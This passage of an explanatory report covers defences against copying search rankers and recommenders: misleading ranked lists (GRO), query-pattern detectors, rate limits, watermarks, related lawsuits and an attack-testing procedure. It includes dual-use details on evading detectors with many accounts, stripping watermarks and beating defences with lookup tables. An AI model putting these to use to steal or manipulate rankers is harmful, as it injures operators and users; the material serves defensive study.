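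Another defence for classifiers gives misleading answers only to queries unlike those of normal users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues think this is hard to apply to recommenders, because real people's histories are so irregular that it is difficult to define an abnormal one.

The most harmful change is also hard to find mathematically, because the operator needs to know how the copy's loss responds to small changes in the output. A probability can change slightly, for example from 0.20 to 0.21, but positions in a list are whole numbers. A small change to the ranker's scores leaves the list unchanged unless it makes two items swap places, so the list has no useful gradient.

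### How GRO trains a misleading ranker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), gets round this obstacle. It aims to keep the target ranker's own loss low and make the loss of any copy high:

minimise (target's loss − copy's loss)

The copy in this formula is itself trained to imitate the target as closely as possible. The operator doesn't have the attacker's copy, so GRO trains a substitute alongside the target. This model, called the student, learns from the target's lists with the same loss as Yue and colleagues' attack. The researchers give it the target's architecture, on the assumption that the worst case is an attacker who knows it. Training then repeats these steps:

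1. The target makes a top-k list for a history from its training data.
2. GRO writes the list as a table of zeros and ones, called a swap matrix. It has a row for each position and a column for each item in the catalogue.
3. The student scores every item, and GRO uses the matrix to put the scores of the listed items in the target's order and calculate the student's loss.
4. GRO calculates the gradient of that loss for every cell of the matrix. This estimates how the loss would change if a different item held each position.
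5. In each row, it marks the item with the largest gradient. The marked items form a second matrix, which represents the list that would mislead the student most.
6. An extra loss, the swap loss, trains the target to move towards the second matrix.

The two models train together on:

total loss = target's loss + student's loss + λ × swap loss

The target's loss keeps its recommendations useful, while the student's loss trains the student to imitate the target as the target changes. The weight λ sets how strongly GRO trains the target to return misleading lists.

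When training ends, the operator discards the student and deploys the target. Unlike random replacement, GRO adds no step to each request, but it makes training take longer. The researchers reduce the extra time by training the target normally first and adding GRO only for the last stage.

### A worked example

Suppose the catalogue has four items and the target's top three are items 3, 1 and 4, in that order. The swap matrix is:

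| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The student scores items 1 to 4 as 1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Multiplying the matrix by these scores gives 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5, which are the student's scores in the target's order. Item 2 is the only item outside the list, so it serves as the comparison for all three positions. With margins of 0.5 for order and 1.0 for membership, the penalties are:

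| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 over position 2 | 1.0 − 1.4 + 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Position 2 over position 3 | 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Position 1 over item 2 | 0.2 − 1.4 + 1.0 | 0 |
| Position 2 over item 2 | 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Position 3 over item 2 | 0.2 − 1.5 + 1.0 | 0 |

GRO adds the penalties instead of averaging them, so the student's loss is 1.3. Raising the score in position 1 slightly lowers the loss by the same amount, so the slope is −1. Raising the score in position 2 increases one penalty and reduces two others, so the slope is also −1. Raising the score in position 3 only increases a penalty, so the slope is +1.

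The gradient for each cell is the slope for its position multiplied by the student's score for its item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | Item 2 |
| Position 2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | Item 2 |
| Position 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Item 4 |

The most misleading list would be 2, 2, 4, because the student rates item 2 as least likely to deserve first place. But no real list can contain the same item twice, and a target that returned such lists would be useless.

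The swap loss is a compromise between the two lists. For each position, it compares the target's own score for the current item with its score for the suggested one:

swap loss = average of max(0, score of current item − score of suggested item + margin)

Suppose the target scores items 1 to 4 as 2.5, 1.0, 3.0 and 2.0, and the margin is zero. The differences are 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 for the first position, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 for the second and 0 for the third, where item 4 is already in place. The swap loss is the mean of these differences, 3.5/3 ≈ 1.17. Training can reduce this loss by raising the target's score for item 2 and lowering its scores for items 3 and 1.

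Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that if the swap loss reached zero, the target would rank each suggested item at the position where it first appears in the suggested list. In this example, item 2 would come first and item 4 third, with item 3 or item 1 between them, and one of the target's original top two would have dropped out. In practice, the target's ordinary loss works against such changes, so the swap loss need not reach zero.

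The example also shows why repeats are common. Every gradient in a row is the same slope multiplied by the student's scores, so unless the slope is zero, the largest gradient always belongs to the item that the student scores highest or lowest. Even for a list of 100, the suggestions will usually be one or two items repeated many times. The researchers expect items from the original list to fill most of the remaining places, which helps explain how a target trained this way can still make useful recommendations.

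### How GRO performed

Zhang, Chen and colleagues protected a BERT4Rec recommender on MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Steam, then attacked it with Yue and colleagues' autoregressive method. The attacker had 3,000 histories and saw 100 items at a time. The researchers measured the hit ratio and NDCG of the target and the copy, ranking the right item against the whole catalogue instead of against 100 random others.

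GRO did better than two simpler defences, shuffling each list and reversing it, on both MovieLens datasets. The protected target made better recommendations with GRO than with either alternative, and the copy made worse ones.

Shuffling and reversing a list are easy to beat on usefulness, however. Shuffling a list of 100 leaves the first item with only a one-in-ten chance of staying in the top ten, and reversing it moves the ten best items to the bottom. Few operators would consider either. The study doesn't compare GRO with random replacement or shorter lists, which would be more realistic alternatives.

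The results were worse for users on Steam, where the target trained with GRO recommended slightly less well than one whose lists were shuffled or reversed. The researchers call this an acceptable sacrifice because GRO greatly weakened the copy, while the other two defences failed. But if they shuffled all 100 items, doing slightly worse than a shuffled list would mean a large loss of recommendation quality. Operators would learn more by comparing GRO with the undefended ranker instead.

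Shuffling and reversing the lists failed as defences on Steam, where the copy sometimes recommended better than the lists users were given. A shuffled list still contains the right 100 items, so the attacker can train the copy using the part of the loss that depends on which items are listed. The copy learns from many such lists and produces its own order, so it can rank items better than the single, randomly ordered list each user sees.

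Zhang, Chen and colleagues also varied the number of histories, reporting the results for MovieLens-1M:

| Histories | Quality of recommendations to users | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | GRO much better than reversing | GRO and reversing about equally harmful |
| 3,000 | GRO better than shuffling and reversing | GRO the most harmful |
| 5,000 | GRO better than shuffling and reversing | GRO more harmful than shuffling; reversing no longer protected the target |

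Reversing the list looked as strong as GRO with 1,000 histories but failed with 5,000, so testing a defence only at a small budget can mislead. GRO may also fail at a larger budget.

GRO also worked when the attacker used a different type of model from the student it had trained against, which matters because the operator won't know what the attacker is using. The student was a BERT4Rec model, but NARM copies of the BERT4Rec target were still worst under GRO. However, all the copies were trained with the same loss as the student. Later attacks use other losses, such as Sim4Rec's listwise loss, and lists designed to mislead a model trained with one loss may work less well against one trained with another.

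The tests also measured only how well the copies recommend. They didn't measure the copies' agreement with the target or try using them to promote items. GRO therefore seems to reduce the value of a stolen recommender, but its effect on manipulation is unknown. A copy could have a low hit ratio because it has accurately learned the target's misleading lists, in which case it might still be useful for testing an attack.

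### Choosing the weight

The weight λ sets how much usefulness the operator gives up for protection, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues offer little help in choosing it. They tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and found no clear relationship between the weight and the results. They also report conflicting best values for two datasets. For MovieLens-20M, they first give 1.0 and, a few sentences later, 0.1. For Steam, they first give 0.001 and then 0.01. For MovieLens-1M, they give only 0.1.

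The inconsistency matters because the researchers go on to suggest that the best weight depends on the swap loss after training, which was close to 1 on MovieLens-20M and close to 0.001 on Steam. With the first pair of weights, the best value would equal the swap loss. With the second pair, it would be a tenth of the swap loss on one dataset and ten times the swap loss on the other. The researchers say the idea needs more investigation.

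An operator would therefore have to test different weights on their own data. Testing each one requires training the target again, running an extraction attack on it and measuring both models. The operator may also have to repeat the search each time they retrain the recommender, so GRO takes much more work to maintain than a limit on list length.

GRO would also need changes before it could protect a search engine. Its swap matrix has a column for every item in the catalogue, whereas a reranker orders a different set of passages for each query. Misleading lists might do less harm to a copy of a search ranker, because the copy can learn much of its ranking from public data.

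Later work has not settled how effective GRO is. Zhao and colleagues describe it as effective, but the only defence they report testing against LLM4MEA is random replacement. It is unclear whether GRO would mislead a copy trained on histories chosen by a language model, which are closer to real ones than those in the GRO tests.

Some newer defences are designed for cases where copying may succeed. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes a watermark meant to survive extraction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had argued against relying on watermarks because they don't stop anyone from stealing a model. A watermark could still be useful to an operator whose users would notice altered lists, because it is meant to help prove later where a copy came from.

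## Detecting copying and proving it afterwards

An operator who doesn't want to alter the ranked lists can look for visitors collecting them, or plant a signal in the ranker that will show up in a copy. Detection can stop the copying while the attacker is still gathering lists. A planted signal helps only once a copy exists, and only if the operator can find and query that copy.

### Looking for a copier's queries

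Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *PRADA: Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks*, proposed a detector that studies how far apart one client's queries are. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest stored query that came from the same client and that the model put in the same category.
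2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It runs the Shapiro–Wilk test on the rest. The test gives a number, W, that is close to 1 when the values follow a bell curve.
4. It raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues found that the distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a bell curve. Most extraction attacks of the time started with some real pictures and altered them by a fixed step, so many of the distances between their queries were nearly the same.

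On a classifier of handwritten digits, the detector caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a classifier of traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but set off many false alarms for one kind of honest client, a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The car's pictures of one sign are nearly identical but very different from its pictures of other signs, so the distances between pictures don't follow a bell curve.

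Honest users of a ranker often send requests that closely resemble their previous ones. Each history that a recommender receives from a customer is the previous one plus an item, and people often reword a search several times. An attacker who builds autoregressive histories also adds one item at a time, so the distances between requests may not distinguish attackers from honest users. Juuti and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the operator of a ranker would also have to decide how to measure the distance between two histories and what to use in place of categories.

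The detector also needs at least 100 distances before it starts. Yue and colleagues' histories for Steam and Beauty have 50 items, so if the attacker uses each account for only one history, each account makes about 50 requests, too few to start the detector.

Newer attacks get past Juuti and colleagues' detector even on images. *ES Attack* (2020) reports a test in which the detector flagged none of 300,000 synthetic queries, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it misses several attacks that use unrelated public pictures or synthetic ones. Juuti and colleagues' own results suggest a reason. The detector usually raised the alarm soon after an attacker switched from one kind of query to another, so it may miss attacks that use only one kind.

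Juuti and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who adds dummy queries to restore the bell curve. They estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. The true number is probably higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need without creating the queries, and several simple ways of creating them failed. But an attacker can avoid most of the dummy queries by spreading the attack over several accounts, since the detector checks each client separately.

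Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem for customers who send many queries. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries. At a rate of 0.1% per block, a customer who sends 6,000 queries would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, if the blocks were independent.

### Rate limits and many accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests one account or internet address can make in a given time. The number of accounts an attacker needs is:

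accounts = total requests / (daily limit × number of days)

With a limit of 100 requests a day and a month to work in, the attacks from earlier sections would need these numbers:

| Copy | Requests | Accounts needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' small copy of a reranker | 600 | 1 |
| Their large copy | 20,511 | 7 |
| Wei and colleagues' method, with as many queries | 75,207 | 26 |
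| Yue and colleagues' copy, Beauty | 250,000 | 84 |
| Yue and colleagues' copy, MovieLens-1M | about 1,000,000 | 334 |

For search, a limit strict enough that it might annoy some honest users would only force the attacker to open seven accounts. For a recommender, the table may understate the number of accounts needed. If each of the 5,000 histories needs a new account, the attacker needs 5,000 accounts, but each makes only 50 requests on Beauty, well below the limit. The operator would do better to limit how quickly someone can open accounts, clear a history or start again without signing in. The researchers ran these studies on their own models, so the results don't show how many such accounts an operator would catch.

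The lawsuit between Google and SerpApi gives some idea of how requests are spread in practice. Google introduced an anti-bot system called SearchGuard in January 2025. It alleges that SerpApi got round the system with simulated browsers and sent hundreds of millions of automated requests from many internet addresses, according to IlSoftware.it's *Google perde contro SerpApi ma non rinuncia alla guerra contro lo scraping* (2026). If Google's claims are right, limits on single addresses did not stop a determined company even at Google, and the 20,511 requests for a large copy would be hard to find among so many. An attacker could also buy the result lists from a scraping company without ever contacting the search engine.

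Examining accounts together may work better than examining them one at a time. Yue and colleagues draw the first item of every history uniformly from the catalogue, whereas real customers usually start with something popular. Thousands of new accounts whose first clicks cover the catalogue evenly would therefore stand out, even though a single account that starts with an obscure shampoo would not. An attacker who knew about this check could start from popular items, but the copy would then learn less about the rest of the catalogue. The operator would have to test the check on real traffic.

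Juuti and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by either blocking the client or sending it altered answers. An operator could add random items only to the recommendation lists of suspicious accounts. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get slightly worse recommendations instead of losing access.

### Planting a sequence in a recommender

A watermark is a planted behaviour that a copy inherits and its owner can later test for. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, plant a sequence of items that no real customer would choose. (The team includes the developers of GRO, the method that trains a ranker to return misleading lists.) Their method, AOW, has four steps:

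1. Train the recommender normally.
2. Choose a first item, give it to the recommender as a history, and pick the next item at random from the 100 with the lowest scores. Repeat until the sequence is long enough.
3. Add copies of the sequence to the training data, one for every ten real histories, and train the recommender again.
4. To test a suspect, submit the first item, then the first two, and so on, and check whether the next planted item appears near the top of each list.

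On MovieLens-1M this means adding 604 copies of the sequence to 6,040 real histories. A sequence of five items gives four tests.

The watermark reduces recommendation quality less than GRO does. Zhang, Long and colleagues compared both with an undefended BERT4Rec recommender, which the original GRO study did not do. The table shows recall@10, with items ranked against the whole catalogue.

| Dataset | No defence | GRO | Planted sequence |
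|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 20.2% | 18.1% | 19.7% |
| MovieLens-20M | 15.0% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Steam | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Beauty | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The planted sequence may reduce recommendation accuracy more in other models. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* reports that it cut a NARM recommender's recall@10 on MovieLens-1M from 27.6% to 23.2%.

Zhang, Long and colleagues then copied the watermarked recommender with Yue and colleagues' attack, using 3,000 histories. This is how often the next planted item appeared in the copy's top ten, for sequences that start with the least popular item:

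| Dataset | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| MovieLens-20M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steam | 100% | 100% | 90% | 69% |
| Beauty | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Short sequences survived copying best, but they are weaker evidence of copying. A ranker that ordered MovieLens-1M's 3,416 films at random would put a given film in the top ten about once in 342 tries. A two-item sequence provides only one such test. A five-item sequence provides four, and a random ranker would pass all of them about once in 14 billion tries. An operator could plant several short sequences instead of one long one, but this would add a few odd recommendations.

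Real rankers don't order films at random, so the operator also needs to know how often a ranker that wasn't copied would pass the watermark test. Zhang, Long and colleagues found that their unwatermarked recommender never passed, but they had used that same model to choose the unlikely items, so it was bound to fail. It would be better to test recommenders that other people had trained on similar data.

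### What removes the planted sequence

Someone who has a copy can train it further. On MovieLens-20M, Zhang, Long and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked recommender on new artificial histories. With a five-item sequence, the planted items reached the top ten every time when the new histories equalled 1% of the original number, 74% of the time at 5%, every time at 10%, and 23% of the time at 20%. The dip at 5% suggests that the results vary a good deal from run to run.

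They argue that attackers will rarely have so much data, and that heavy fine-tuning also made the recommendations much worse. But a competitor that deploys the copy will collect histories from its own customers and retrain on them, which could gradually erase the watermark even if nobody is trying to remove it. Retraining on real histories might also improve the recommendations.

The test also works only if the suspect sells the planted items. The suspect could block it by refusing to answer histories to which its own model assigns a very low probability, such as the planted sequence.

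A related method marks the data instead of the model. In an example from *Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024), the owner plants the sequence "books, headphones, apples" in a dataset, and a recommender trained on it learns to suggest apples after the first two items. If the dataset leaks, that suggestion can show that someone trained on it, whichever model they used.

### Counting green items

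*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* describes GREW, which spreads the signal over every list. For each history, a secret key divides the catalogue into green and red items, with about a third green. GREW raises the scores of green items slightly if they were already close to the top, and by more when the recommender is unsure. The owner later collects lists from a suspect, uses the key to colour the items again, and counts the green ones. The test is:

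Z = (share of green items − 0.33) / √(0.33 × 0.67 / N)

Here N is the number of items counted. A Z above 4 is supposed to mean a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

The results reported for GREW and AOW are not directly comparable because they measure different quantities. After extraction from BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the published table gives GREW 95.9% and AOW 26.1%. GREW's figure is a confidence level, one minus the p-value. AOW's is identical to the recall@1 (the share of planted items ranked first) that Zhang, Long and colleagues had published. Recall of 26.1% does not mean 26.1% confidence, because a random ranking would put even one of the four planted items first only about once in 850 tries. The same AOW copy ranked every planted item in its top five.

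GREW's own test can also give false positives. An ordinary SASRec recommender without a watermark returned 33.93% green items over 120,800 recommendations. The formula gives a Z of 6.9 for this result, so the owner would have wrongly concluded that the model was a copy. The published scores for watermarked recommenders, such as 182 for SASRec, match the results of comparing each model with its version before watermarking, which the owner doesn't have for somebody else's recommender.

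The copies scored only 5.1 and 6.5, lower than the innocent model's score against the nominal 33%. If the researchers counted the same number of items, 6.5 is an excess of just 0.9 percentage points, while the share of green items in the three unwatermarked recommenders ranged from 29.9% to 33.9%. The watermarked originals had a much stronger signal, with 45% to 59% green items, so GREW should identify a stolen original far more reliably than a copy trained on its lists.

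The problem is partly that the formula counts every item as independent evidence. GREW deliberately gives similar items the same colour, and recommendation lists contain many similar items. In the extreme case where all 20 items in a list share a colour, each list provides only one independent observation, and a Z of 6.5 falls to about 1.5.

The owner can avoid the formula by recolouring the suspect's lists with thousands of random keys. If the real key gives a larger green share than each of 9,999 random keys, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 10,000. The test needs no assumption about what an innocent recommender would return, but the owner must fix the real key before looking at the suspect's lists.

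GREW also made copying less exact. Agreement@10 fell from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec and from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec, though the BERT4Rec copy's recall rose slightly.

### Watermarks in embedding services

Companies also sell embeddings, the vectors that a dense retriever compares. A customer can buy enough of them to train a copy of the embedding model. EmbMarker, from *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023), hides a signal in the vectors. The provider chooses a secret set of trigger words and a secret target vector, then mixes the target into the vector of any text that contains those words:

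vector sold = (1 − w) × true vector + w × target vector, rescaled to length 1

The weight w is the number of trigger words in the text divided by m, capped at 1. If m is 4 and the true vector has a cosine similarity of 0 to the target, one trigger word raises the returned vector's similarity to 0.32, two raise it to 0.71, and four make it identical to the target. Few ordinary texts contain several trigger words, so most customers get nearly normal vectors.

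To test a suspect model, the provider sends it some texts full of trigger words and others with none. If the vectors it returns for the trigger texts are clearly closer to the target vector than those for the other texts, the suspect probably learned from the provider's vectors. According to the EmbMarker paper, the best trigger words depend on the texts a thief submits, which the provider can't know in advance.

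*WARDEN* (2024) showed how to remove this watermark. The attack, CSE, compares the distances between pairs of texts in the purchased vectors with those in another embedding model. Pairs whose distances differ unusually are likely to include texts with trigger words, and the attacker can then remove the direction that these texts' vectors share. WARDEN counters this by using several target vectors, so that the attacker has to find more of them. The provider can test each one separately.

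All these tests require the suspect's vectors. A search engine built on a copied model shows only a ranked list, so the tests can't be run on it without access to the model. Texts with many trigger words might appear together in its results more often than expected, but that would be much weaker evidence.

### Google's planted results of 2011

Google used planted search results to test whether Bing was copying it. In late 2010 its engineers made up about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and put an unrelated page at the top of Google's results for each. Twenty engineers then searched Google for these words in Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar installed, and clicked on the planted pages. Within weeks, Bing showed the same pages for some of the queries, between seven and nine of the 100 according to Search Engine Land. Google published the experiment in February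 2011 and accused Microsoft of copying.

Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share them, and that this was one of more than 1,000 signals in its ranking. The planted pages were good evidence that information had passed from Google's results to Bing, because nothing else connected the pages to those queries. They didn't show that Microsoft had trained a ranker on Google's lists, and they reveal little about ordinary queries, where Bing had many other signals besides a few clicks.

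Planting results for made-up queries would miss most of the attacks in this field. Google's engineers sent those queries to Bing themselves, through the toolbar, but someone training a copy chooses their own queries and would never send "hiybbprqag". To catch them, the operator would have to plant results in searches that real people make.

### Google's suit against SerpApi

Google based its suit on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. The suit is about collecting and reselling search results, not training a ranker on them, but anyone copying a ranker would have to collect results in the same way.

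In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's first complaint against SerpApi. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) explains that she treated web addresses, snippets and factual index data as public facts that copyright doesn't protect. Google can't bring that part of the claim again. Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* reports that, for results that include copyrighted material such as licensed images, Google had failed to show that the copyright owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard on their behalf. The judge let Google rewrite this part.

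The judge did agree with Google that disguising browsers, rotating internet addresses and solving CAPTCHAs can count as circumvention, and that a company need not own the copyright to sue. But circumvention breaks this law only if the barrier protects copyrighted works with their owners' permission.

Google's rewritten complaint against SerpApi failed in November. Google had not alleged enough for the court to infer that the content was creative enough for protection, according to Weld's *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that Google had until 30 November to try again, and stresses that the judge did not rule scraping lawful.

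### Which legal claims fit a copied ranking

Under the DMCA ruling, a shop that writes its own product descriptions and takes its own photographs may still have a claim, because it wouldn't need anyone else's permission to guard them. The claim would cover the text and pictures but not the shop's product ranking, and a copier who collects only item numbers might not take anything protected.

Ordinary copyright also doesn't fit this kind of copying well. An attacker who trains a copy never sees the target ranker's code or weights, and the copy has its own weights. The lists are closer to facts about what the ranker returned. A copyright claim would be much stronger against an employee who took the model file.

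Trade-secret law has a similar gap. It can protect weights and training data that a company keeps confidential, but the company shows its ranked lists to every visitor. American law also generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. A copier who used fake accounts or broke into the system would find that defence harder to use.

A contract claim is probably the best fit where the copier had an account, because the terms of service can forbid automated collection and the training of competing models. In 2022 a trial court found that hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, although an appeals court in the same dispute had warned against "information monopolies". SerpApi cites that warning in its own defence. Contract claims are weaker against visitors who never signed in and against a company that bought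 the lists from someone else. The operator must also link the copy to a particular customer, and request logs may be more useful for this than a watermark that is the same for everybody.

### When a court orders the sharing

In one case, however, American law requires a search company to share data that a copier would want. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and its final judgment requires Google to give some of this data to certain rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, says the user data covers queries, rankings and how people interact with the results page. A rival could use clicks to learn which results people preferred, which it couldn't learn from scraped lists.

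Under the order, Google has to release index data only once and user data a capped number of times, with privacy safeguards, according to FindLaw. It must also license its search results to rivals, who can use them for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, Sharma reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restricts the data and search results to companies, including AI companies, that meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and plan to compete in search, and requires them to prove this again every year.

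Google argues that sharing its search data would expose trade secrets it could never recover, PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to* reports. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had shared nothing because the licence terms and privacy rules weren't ready, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The judge refused to pause the order because sharing was still months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* adds that the court must get 45 days' notice before any sharing starts, and that Google can then ask again for a pause.

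The committee overseeing the remedies is also considering what recipients may do with the results. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that in November the committee told the court that AI companies could receive the results without being able to use them for "grounding", or basing a language model's answers on them. A rule against training a ranker on the results would be harder to enforce because training would happen on the recipient's own computers. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the appeals court will hear Google's case in January 2027. The order binds only Google, so other operators have no duty under it to share their rankings.

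## Testing a ranker and its defences

The published experiments used different target rankers, data and budgets, so an operator can't use them to work out how exposed their own ranker is. The operator can measure this by attacking an offline version of their system, which doesn't affect users. They also have the ranker's weights and training data, so they can check things an outsider would have to guess.

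The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down what the attacker can see and do, and what they want.
2. Train copies with several request budgets and several types of model.
3. Plot each copy's agreement with the target ranker against the number of requests sent.
4. Use the copies to design manipulated documents, histories or fake users.
5. Try these on the target ranker and measure how many succeed.
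6. Turn on a defence and repeat steps 2 to 5 with an attacker who knows about it.
7. Measure what the defence costs ordinary users.

### Setting up the attack

In a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) give guidelines for choosing a defence based on the goal and available resources. A shop might assume an attacker has 100 accounts, can read every product title, sees 30 recommendations at a time and can send 250,000 requests a month. The attacker's goal might be to put an unpopular product into the top ten for 1% of users. The shop should set that 1% before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily decide that the measured figure is acceptable.

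The budget should count every request, including those that check trial edits. Running the attack with budgets a factor of ten apart, such as 2,500, 25,000 and 250,000, shows roughly where extra requests stop helping, and a rate limit above that point does little.

A defence should be tested against several types of copy, because it may work against only some of them. *Model Privacy* (2025) evaluates defences against four kinds of learning algorithm, from nearest neighbours to neural networks, and considers attackers whose method the defender doesn't know. An operator can train two or three types of copy and report the best one at each budget, since an attacker can choose the best one too. The test queries or histories should come from real users, not from the attacker's own data.

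In step 5, the operator measures how often an attack designed on the copy succeeds on the copy and on the target ranker, and how often an attack designed directly on the target succeeds there. Suppose the first two rates are 40% and 10%. If the third is 38%, a better copy could make the attack much more dangerous. If it is only 12%, the target resists this kind of attack, and a better copy would add little.

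The operator should also vary the attack. When Liu and colleagues put their triggers at the front of passages, 15.2% of the passages reached MiniLM's top 100, compared with 9.6% for triggers in the middle and 17.2% for triggers at the end. Testing only one position could have underestimated the risk.

### A ranker that never saw the target's lists

Much of a copy's agreement with its target can come from public data, so the operator also trains a surrogate without the target's result lists and runs the same attack with both. In Liu and colleagues' published control, triggers from such a surrogate put about 12 of 500 passages in MiniLM's top 50, while triggers from the copy put 51 there, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Without this control, an operator might restrict their result lists to stop an attack that works just as well with a public model.

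To test whether an attacker needs a copy of the target ranker, the control should change only the surrogate. Liu and colleagues also tried three older attacks, designed on a separate BERT ranker trained on public data. The best of these put 3.8% of passages in MiniLM's top 100, compared with 15.2% for their own triggers, and they concluded that attackers need a copy. But the older attacks also used a different method to generate text, so this comparison can't show whether the surrogate or the method mattered.

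A recommender that works from item numbers has no public equivalent, so its operator could use a bestseller list or a model trained only on product titles as the control.

### Two trainings with different seeds

An operator can estimate roughly how closely a very good copy would agree with the target ranker by training the target twice, changing only the random seed, and measuring the agreement between the two versions. Without this check, an operator whose copies reach 75% agreement might conclude that a quarter of the ranking is still secret, even if two trainings of their own model agree no more than that.

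Together, these two controls give the agreement plot a floor and a ceiling. If the surrogate trained without the target's lists has an agreement@10 of 0.45 and the two seeds agree at 0.80, a copy at 0.70 has closed 71% of the gap:

(0.70 − 0.45) / (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.71

If a defence lowers the copy's score to 0.60, the copy has still closed 43% of the gap. The operator should measure all of these against the target's original lists, even when the defence changes what the attacker sees.

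Seeds also matter when measuring how much a defence worsens results for users. If recall differs by half a point between two ordinary training runs, a half-point drop after turning on a defence may be normal variation. Training each version several times gives a better idea of how large that variation is. *ADAGE* (2025), a study of defences for models that work on networks such as citation graphs, averages its results over five runs.

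### Ranking the whole catalogue

Many recommender studies rank the right item against only 100 random others, which can hide serious harm to users. Suppose a defence moves the right product for each user from 8th to 400th in a catalogue of 54,542. On the full catalogue, recall@10 falls from 1 to 0, because no user sees the right product in their top ten. But among 100 randomly chosen other products, an average of only 0.7 rank above the right one, so it almost always makes the top ten and recall@10 stays close to 1. An operator who relied on the sampled test would wrongly conclude that the defence does users no harm.

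The same shortcut also flatters promotion attacks and poor copies.

### A crude attack that needs no copy

Making a ranker harder to copy may not make it harder to manipulate, so operators should check by running the simplest attack they can think of. In search, that means putting the query at the front of the document. In a recommender, it could mean creating fake users who choose the promoted item together with popular ones.

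The crude attack has to face the same filters as the others. Putting the query at the front lifted far more of Liu and colleagues' passages into MiniLM's top 50 than triggers did, but their spam filter also caught more of them. If the filter is equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful edits, the share that would both reach the top 50 and escape it is:

| Spam threshold | Query at the front | Full trigger |
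|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 58.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.15 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The crude attack does at least as well at every threshold. Triggers would still suit an attacker who loses an account each time the filter catches something, because more of them get past it. But a worse copy would not stop an attacker who can try many pages cheaply. This operator should spend money on filters before extraction defences.

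### Why the attacker must know about the defence

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), a paper on protecting classifiers, criticises detectors that track queries, partly because they fail against attackers who adapt or work together. Its own method gives misleading answers to queries that look unusual. In *ModelGuard* (2024), Tang, Dai and colleagues tested this method, along with several other defences that alter a classifier's probabilities, against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

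Their strongest attack uses a lookup table. The attacker makes up many sets of probabilities, runs the defence on each and records the result. When the target returns an altered answer, the attacker finds all the made-up sets that the defence turned into that answer, and trains the copy on their average.

The next table shows the accuracy of copies of an image classifier that was 85.7% accurate. MAD chooses probabilities that push a copy's training in the wrong direction. ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S are Tang and colleagues' own defences.

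| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Best attack without the lookup table | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
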